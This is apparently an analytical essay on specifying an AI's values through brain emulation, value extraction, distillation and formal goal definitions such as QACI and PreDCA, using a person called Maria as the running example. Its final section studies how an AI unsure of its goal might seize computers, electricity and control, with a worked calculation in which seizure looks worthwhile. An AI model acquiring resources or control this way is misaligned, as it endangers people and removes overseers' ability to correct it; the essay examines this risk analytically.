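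A less ambitious question is easy to answer. Ramaswamy shows that about 40 experiments are enough to find a set of neurons that produces the behaviour but wouldn't do so without at least one particular neuron, even in a brain with 100 billion neurons. One way is to list the neurons and look for a point where the behaviour occurs with the first k switched on but not with the first k − 1. Each test halves the part of the list left to search, so 37 tests are enough, and together they would take only 4 × 10^19 FLOP. However, the set might contain billions of irrelevant neurons, and the essential one might just help Maria to keep her eyes open.

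Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found a similar pattern in simple artificial neural networks. Finding neurons that respond to a given concept in a set of examples is easy, but finding a small group of neurons that reproduces the network's behaviour is intractable in the worst case, even for networks with few layers. No fast method can guarantee even an approximate answer to the second problem.

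Adolfi and colleagues also distinguish a circuit that matches the network on particular inputs from one that matches it on every possible input. Finding the first kind is hard, but researchers can translate the task into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. Finding the second kind belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. This may help explain why circuits that look right in tests sometimes fail on new data. Such failures are a serious problem for value extraction, because an AI would need an account of Maria's values that holds in untested situations.

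All these results concern the worst case. In a 2020 letter on *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, reviewers for the journal eLife accepted the proof but said it shows only that at least one circuit is hard to analyse. They pointed out that a famous problem of the same type is hard only in a narrow range of cases, and that real brain circuits might be much easier. They also argued that someone can understand a circuit in the usual sense, by knowing what it computes and how, without being able to answer Ramaswamy's questions.

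Evidence from the fruit fly supports the reviewers. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* reports that the simple model Shiu and colleagues built from the fly's wiring accurately predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to extend its mouthparts towards it. So researchers can sometimes find the neurons that matter without an impossible search. But a feeding reflex is far simpler than a resolution to eat less sugar. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against the hope that the structure of trained artificial networks makes the hard questions about them easy.

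### What work on artificial networks suggests

Artificial neural networks are the closest thing researchers have to an emulation they can inspect, because they can record and change every number inside one. Recent results from these networks are more encouraging than those of the microprocessor study.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI agents on explaining 84 small circuits that perform known tasks, such as counting and sorting. Each agent observed a component, guessed what it did and tested the guess by interfering with the component. The highest scores were 79% for identifying the general role of each component and 83% for identifying the overall task of each circuit. An agent also correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit that an ordinary language model uses for addition.

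The conditions were fairly easy, since the 84 circuits averaged about two components each and Khan and colleagues told the agents which components to study. Even so, the agents' descriptions of the components scored no more than 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with sensible guesses and went wrong when testing them. Newer models will probably do better, so the shortage of skilled people to interpret a brain may be temporary.

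Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, come closer to reading values. They studied what language models do when two values conflict, as when a user asks for help with something dangerous. They trained a weighted sum of a model's internal activity to predict which value would win. They then combined what they had learned from some pairs of values to make predictions about a new pair.

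On new pairs, the average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With training examples from the pair being tested, the formula scored 0.79 to 0.88 before the model wrote anything, while a program that used only the text scored 0.68 to 0.70. So the internal activity contained useful information that the simple text program did not capture.

The formula takes almost no compute to run, but Che and Wu had to specify which two values were in conflict and train it on the models' responses, as judged by another AI. A similar formula for Maria would need examples of her choices, so someone would have to observe what she does before reading her values this way. If 1,000 one-minute choices were enough, collecting them from the emulation would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The method was also weaker on conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty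 and privacy, and these are often the conflicts people find difficult.

Researchers can also easily mislabel a signal. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a pattern of activity in a language model that tracks "value" in a technical sense, meaning how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They then trained copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The chosen word produced the strongest signal of any option 36% of the time, up from 21%. Artificially raising the signal on a word in the list did not make the model choose it more often, and they concluded that the signal reflects confidence, not how desirable the word is. Without that test, someone could easily conclude that the signal measures how much the model likes the word. A researcher who found a similar signal in Maria's brain would need to run the same kind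 of check.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested a signal by its effect on a language model's choices. They induced a positive or negative state while the model was in one of two meaningless "zones", switched the state off, and let the model choose a zone. Seven models chose as one would expect if the states mattered to them, and stronger states had larger effects. They argue that asking a model whether its internal states are good or bad reveals little, because it may just repeat a script from its training. A similar experiment on an emulation could show that a signal influences Maria's choices, whatever she says about it, but not whether she would want it to.

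In each of these studies, the researchers decided in advance what to look for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They warn that the gap between what AI models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow. Reading values from a mechanism currently works best as a check on answers that researchers have obtained in some other way.

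### Distilling an emulation into a cheaper model

Another way to reduce the compute needed is distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the emulation. The smaller model would be a surrogate, but it would have a much better source of data than a living person, because researchers could put the emulated Maria in any situation they liked, as often as they liked, and record every neuron. If the smaller model needed only 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for matching human abilities, it would use a thousandth of the emulation's compute.

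Most of the extra compute would go into producing the training examples:

compute for examples = number of examples × length of each × running cost.

Generating a million examples of how Maria responds in the next ten seconds would take 10^25 FLOP, as much as emulating her for about four months. Generating a million examples of how her views change over a year would take 3 × 10^31 FLOP, as much as about 300,000 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Even if a thousand of these year-long examples were enough, they would take 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

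Short examples are also easier to learn from. If each brain region communicates with the rest through a limited set of signals, researchers could train a separate small model to imitate each region, using billions of spikes per second as training data. Maria's speech, at 150 words a minute and 10 bits per word, provides only 25 bits per second. Matching the spikes in the next few seconds is a well-defined task, and researchers can check each model against the emulation in situations outside the training data.

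Distillation is promising for predicting what Maria would say this afternoon, but much less so for predicting what she would conclude after a thousand years of reflection. The best training example would be a complete run of the reflection, but anyone who had run it would already have the answer. The alternative is to train the model on single days and run it for 365,000 of them in a row. Any consistent error in how the model learns from one day to the next would then build up, as it would in a flawed emulation.

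It would not avoid the moral problem of running an emulation either, because producing the examples could mean putting someone through years of experience. Linssen and Koene regard an accurate emulation as a person who might have a claim to human rights. If they are right, silencing parts of the emulated Maria's brain or restarting her 10,000 times would be an experiment on a person. Maria could consent before the scan, but the emulated Maria might change her mind, and restoring a saved state would erase her objection.

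## How the order of arrival affects value-specification schemes

An emulated person can advise an AI only if someone finishes the emulation before the AI has to act. So the choice of value-specification scheme depends on what arrives first: emulations of particular people, methods that extract values without emulation, or AI capable enough to do great damage if its goals are wrong. Compute requirements alone don't determine the order, because the slowest part of building an emulation is collecting the data.

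### What sets the date of an emulation

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, so a lack of compute has never held back worm emulation. The obstacle is incomplete recordings of neural activity. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons for a few minutes in worms that cannot move, and under a third in worms that crawl freely.

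Similarly, nobody has the data to build even one human emulation, though there may be enough chips to run several. One emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and one forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, 1% of that stock could run 20.

Sceptics of brain emulation have estimated how soon it could follow human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They assume this AI would design the experiments and write the software, so most of the remaining work would be physical.

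| Step | Time with help from human-level AI | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how neurons change as they learn | 1 to 3 months per batch | Neurons grown in a dish take that long to mature |
| Testing the whole process on mice | At least several months | Each round of tests and fixes takes about two months |
| Scanning a human brain | A year with 16,000 microscopes, or three months with 64,000 | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines there are |
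| Tracing neurons in the images | Very little | AI would replace about 300 billion hours of human checking |

Most of these steps have to happen in sequence. A mouse test means little until researchers have a working model of how neurons learn. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers would want to know beforehand which molecules the scan must capture. The whole process might take six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but over a year is more realistic.

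The biggest unknown is how many measurements of learning neurons researchers would need. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Researchers could replace some of this laboratory work by simulating the molecules around a single synapse, but each simulated measurement would take roughly 10,000 to a million hours on an H100. A million of them would take 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, as much as running an emulation for 80 to 8,000 years. Each simulation would yield more information than an experiment, but probably not enough to justify the extra cost until the algorithms improve.

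Schons's dates do not assume human-level AI. He thinks a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The human estimate is for a generic brain, so an emulation of Maria would come later.

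Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work as much as people familiar with AI progress might expect, because the work consists of dozens of dependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemical processes. The sceptics' estimate of about a year is therefore best read as a lower limit. A year also leaves little time to check slow processes. Comparing a month of learning in an emulated mouse and a real one takes at least a month, and the long reflection that some schemes require would depend on even slower processes.

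The method that needs less compute may not arrive first. A method that needs 10^28 FLOP and uses existing data could arrive decades before one that needs 10^25 FLOP and a scan nobody can yet make. Value extraction has this advantage over emulation only if it works from interviews, behaviour or coarse scans. If it needs a person's complete connectome, it has to wait for the same microscopes as emulation.

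### If emulation comes first

With a working emulation of Maria, developers could let her deliberate before they launched a powerful AI, and then build her conclusions into it. Christiano's 2012 definition would also become easier to use, because the emulation could take the place of H. The AI would no longer have to search for a model that explains her brain recordings, and would only have to estimate what she would eventually conclude.

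The deliberation would have to be fairly short. Twenty emulations at five times human speed could do 100 years of thinking in one calendar year, but each would have thought for only five years.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on an Oxfordshire meeting on whether emulation could arrive in time to make AI safer. It lists three conditions: very capable AI must not be too close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and that effort must not create other serious risks.

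Some participants thought a fast route existed. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and suggested that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost under $100 million. The 16,000 microscopes in the sceptics' estimate would cost about $3–4 billion. Three and a half years after the meeting, researchers have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

In a talk called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines", David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, kept the goal of uploading but rethought the method. He rejected implants that communicate by ultrasound, as well as electron microscopy with the usual stains. He suggested swelling brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes could image it, labelling the receptors at synapses with fluorescent markers, and checking the results on slices of human brain and on tissue grown from human cells. AI would fill in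 parameters that the images did not show. He acknowledged the difficulties but remained hopeful.

Ten years from the workshop is 2033, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. Without an enormous increase in funding, emulation would probably come first only if governments or companies stopped developing more capable AI for long enough. Even then, early spending on emulation might not make much difference. Suppose that an emulation takes T months to build once the pause begins, that earlier research would shorten this by Δ months, and that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The research matters only if the pause collapses during the months it saved, which has a probability of

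e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT).

This is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ / (2.718 × T). The sceptics estimate that $100 million spent before human-level AI would save about 0.3 months out of 12, so it would raise the chance of finishing in time by at most 0.9 percentage points. The formula is sound, but the 0.3-month estimate is a guess. If early work saved three months, the maximum increase would be about 9 points.

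Mitchell Porter, who had criticised the 2012 scheme for hiding the hard problems inside imaginary functions, also objected that anyone with enough hardware and neuroscience to emulate a human brain would most likely already have nonhuman AI. A defender of the indirect approach replied that a solution from Porter's direct study of human decision-making would be welcome, but that nobody had a promising way to find one, whereas defining a goal through a hypothetical person looked approachable.

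Porter's objection about timing has held up well, but his alternative has not happened either. He had expected researchers to draft human-friendly values based on neuroscience before AI became very capable, and later described this as a path the field did not take.

### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Trying to make emulation arrive first could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose researchers discovered how neurons in the cortex learn but could not yet scan a whole human brain. They could not emulate anyone, but an AI company could use the learning rule in its next model. Critics of emulation research therefore expect it to do harm at almost every stage between the first useful results and a finished emulation.

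They doubt that a project could avoid this by keeping its results secret, because it would need many people over many years. They also doubt that it could copy a brain without understanding it. Tools that can copy a whole brain can copy part of one sooner, and researchers short of data will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, as Dalrymple proposed. Filling the gaps this way would also weaken the case for trusting the result, because an artificial learning rule could gradually turn the emulated Maria into someone or something else.

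The sceptics who estimated the timetable think the effect on AI would be tiny. Most recent advances in AI owe little or nothing to neuroscience, so they credit neuroscience with about 3% of AI progress. They estimate that $100 million would pay for about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. The expected speed-up is then

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

Their range is 0.2 to 4 days. The higher figure allows for the possibility that AI progress stalls and the missing idea comes from neuroscience.

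This answer is reasonable for small grants but less reassuring for a project large enough to succeed. At the same rates, $10 billion would bring capable AI forward by about 80 days, and those rates come from a period when neuroscience had little to offer AI developers. A project close to emulating a person would have far more to offer. Some kinds of research also seem safer than others. Mapping a brain's wiring reveals less about how the brain learns than studying synapses as they change, and at least one critic of emulation research accepts that wiring maps might do more good than harm.

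### If extraction comes first

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered it far too risky to make brain emulation a precondition for giving an AI values. She proposed looking for a mathematical procedure that infers an agent's values from a description of its behaviour, its inner workings or both.

Kosoy argued that such a procedure exists by imagining a cooperative alien species with its own values and biases. Thousands of brilliant people studying the aliens for generations would presumably come to understand what the aliens value, and could then do the same for another species. If people can do this repeatedly, Kosoy reasoned, it should be possible to specify the method precisely and automate it, much as one can specify how to infer physical laws from observations.

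A critic replied that physicists can test their theories, while nothing would reveal a mistake in a procedure for extracting values. Anyone can check a prediction of what Maria will say in the next five minutes by waiting, but no event would show whether a procedure had identified her deepest values correctly. Its designers would therefore have to get cognitive science right on the first attempt. Kosoy agreed that testing would be very hard. She suggested calculating how the extracted values rank some simple, precisely described situations, which might expose gross errors but would miss subtler ones.

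Christiano asked what the procedure would return for a committee whose members had not yet settled their differences. It should probably return the compromise they would eventually reach, but their past decisions may not contain it. A person with conflicting wishes poses much the same problem. Kosoy replied that the procedure should give the most weight to decisions made after careful thought. If someone grabs a homeopathic remedy when rushed but chooses a conventional medicine after considering the evidence, the procedure should infer that they want to get well. This works for conflicts people have already thought through, but for questions they have never considered, the procedure would have to predict their reflection, which seems to need an emulation or a very good surrogate.

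If a reliable extraction method arrived before emulation, developers could build Maria's values into an AI before launching it, and the AI would need neither her emulation nor her brain data after that. In a weak sense, extraction has already arrived first, since surrogates can predict people's answers to familiar survey questions. But a scheme that depends on a thousand years of reflection needs a kind of extraction that nobody has demonstrated.

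### If highly capable AI comes first

This is the most likely order. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that AI models complete about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, the length would grow at least tenfold in the year or more that building a human emulation would probably take.

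AI developers specify values without brain data. They write down principles and instructions, collect ratings of a model's answers from people or other AI models, and train the model to give answers that rate highly. This doesn't precisely define what the AI should aim at, but developers can correct mistakes as they find them. The model they start with has already learned a good deal about human values from text.

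*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes another approach that needs no brain data. Its author hopes to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it. The AI would have to contain a suitable concept, and researchers would have to recognise it.

Other schemes give the AI a mathematical definition of its goal and leave it to work out what the definition implies. Christiano's 2012 proposal used brain recordings in that definition. Two later proposals, QACI and PreDCA, do not need brain recordings.

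### Using a file to locate a person

QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A computer generates a large file of random data, the "question", and Maria later stores a reply, the "answer", on the same computer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a real question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

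The random file contains no information about Maria. It works more like an address, because it is so long that the same sequence is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance. Once the AI has found the file in the world, it can learn about the person who read it in any way it likes, such as talking to her or scanning her brain. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, spell out what the definition requires:

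1. Consider every possible universe that a program could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones.
2. Find the question in each universe, using other data stored before and after it as landmarks.
3. Find a way to replace the question with another of the same length while changing as little of the past as possible.
4. Follow the altered universe forward until Maria's answer appears.
5. Read the answer as mathematics that gives every possible action a score.

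Roughly, and leaving out some adjustments, the score of an action a is then

score(a) = Σ weight(i) × s_i(a),

where each i is one combination of a universe and a way of locating the question and answer, and s_i is the scoring that Maria's answer gives in that case. The AI chooses the action that it expects to score highest.

Nobody could calculate this sum exactly, since that would require running whole universes, so Leake and Persson expect the AI to make informed guesses. They also need a safeguard against programs that are meant to locate Maria's answer but make one up instead. Her answer has to carry a signature that people can produce but that is too hard for the AI or any such program to compute. One option is to use a signature that requires a quantum computer to generate and confine the AI to ordinary computers.

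Maria could also answer with a formula that reruns the question and passes her notes to the next version of herself. Over a million rounds of one day each, simulating her brain alone would take about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Even if she had only a one in 100,000 chance each day of being unable to answer, the chain would have about a 0.005% chance of finishing without an interruption. Tamsin Leake's remedy is to put a slightly different version of the question to each of 1,000 copies of Maria in every round and discard garbled or missing replies. This multiplies the compute by 1,000 if anyone runs the simulations. The remedy would not help much if a persuasive but mistaken idea spread to all the copies.

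### Inferring the goals of whoever built the AI

Kosoy later proposed PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Maria qualifies if she could have refused to switch the AI on. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI has to work out which programs are running in it, including those that brains run. It then picks out the agents among them, identifies the precursors, decides which are human, infers what they want, and combines their goals into one.

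Identifying the humans matters because, under some hypotheses, the AI is in a simulation built by someone hostile. The AI would discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building this classifier, though she suggested a very rough model of humans from neuroscience might help.

To infer Maria's goal, the AI compares her with agents that behave at random. Let U be a possible goal and K(U) the number of bits in its shortest description. Then

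g(U) = −log₂(chance that a random policy does at least as well as Maria by the standard of U), and

probability of U ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U)).

A goal is probable if it is simple and she pursues it unusually well.

For example, suppose Maria walks past the bowl of chocolates on ten afternoons and takes a chocolate only on the three when she is tired. A policy of tossing a coin each day has a 17% chance of taking three or fewer, so "eat as little chocolate as possible" gets g = 2.5 bits. The same policy has a 95% chance of taking at least three, so "eat as much as possible" gets only 0.1 bits. If both goals are equally simple, PreDCA assigns the first about 5.5 times the probability of the second. PreDCA assumes that people tend to do well at what they want, so it can distinguish these two explanations, which is not possible in the setting of the theorem about reversed goals.

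But the goal "chocolate when tired, none when rested" fits all ten afternoons, which someone choosing by coin toss would match about once in 1,024 attempts. It scores 10 bits, so the method prefers it if it takes no more than seven extra bits to describe. After 100 afternoons with the same pattern, it would score 100 bits, while "as little as possible" would score about 15. With enough data, the method would conclude that Maria never gives in to temptation and always does what she wants.

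One reader of the proposal raised an extreme version of this problem, in which the AI concludes that a person's goal is to behave exactly as their brain does. Describing that goal might take 10^10 bits, but a long enough record of behaviour would outweigh the length of the description. If the designers draw the random policies with a preference for simple rules instead of by coin toss, the advantage stops growing, because the draw would sometimes produce Maria's own rule. The result then depends on how the designers weight the policies. Kosoy accepts that the goals of imperfect agents are somewhat ambiguous under this definition, and thinks it might be safe to resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously.

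Nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a goal written in mathematics, which is also a practical problem for both PreDCA and QACI. Current training methods adjust a model's behaviour and provide no way to insert such a formula. Supporters reply that defining a goal worth pursuing would be progress even before anyone can use the definition.

### Acting before the goal is known

In the 2012 discussion, a commenter suggested having an AI build the emulation. The AI would run a group of emulated researchers for a fixed time while they worked out what a safe AI should do. It would then hand control to whatever program they produced. Developers would need to know how to make an AI that gives up control on schedule, but they would not have to understand human values in advance. Christiano said similar thinking had led to his own proposal, but he thought such an AI would be hard to define, let alone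 build.

The commenter saw a serious danger in the period before the handover. Until then, the AI's only goal would be to run the emulation properly, so it might destroy the outside world to secure chips and electricity. Building the emulation would probably take at least a year, and ten years of deliberation at five times human speed would take another two. The plan would be worth little to the people outside unless they survived that whole period.

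Christiano's scheme, QACI and PreDCA have no fixed handover, but the AI would have to act while still unsure of its goal. More computing power and control over events would be useful for almost any goal, so the AI would have a reason to acquire them early. Defenders of these schemes expect the uncertainty to make it careful. Even an AI that knew very little about Maria could guess that she would object to large-scale destruction, and one trained on human writing should be sure of it.

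How careful it would be depends on the alternatives. Suppose that with its present resources the AI expects to achieve 50% of the best possible outcome, and that seizing more computers would raise this to 90%. If there is a 30% chance that the seizure would ruin everything Maria values, it still looks better than doing nothing, since 0.7 × 90% = 63%. The AI would hold back only if it thought the risk was above 44%. But if it could ask her first, and the delay cost one percentage point, it would expect

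0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × 49% = 77%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that uncertainty about a goal doesn't make an AI safe by itself. Uncertainty helps when the AI can easily learn more before doing anything irreversible, and when it believes what it learns. One supporter of QACI had the opposite worry, that the AI might do nothing forever because it could never be sure which outcomes its user would have wanted.

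PreDCA defines the AI's goal in terms of what people wanted before the AI started, so during this period the AI can't make its task easier by changing what Maria wants. This doesn't directly protect Maria herself, whose safety depends on the AI inferring early enough that she wants to stay alive. Kosoy suggests adding a rule against actions that could cause catastrophic harm because of the AI's ignorance.

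Even a rough account of human values could reduce the danger if the AI had it at launch. The AI would only need to recognise actions that Maria and nearly everyone else would want it to avoid while she is still reflecting, not predict where her reflection would end. Developers could test part of this before launch by asking the AI to predict Maria's verdicts on hundreds of proposed actions and comparing its predictions with her answers.
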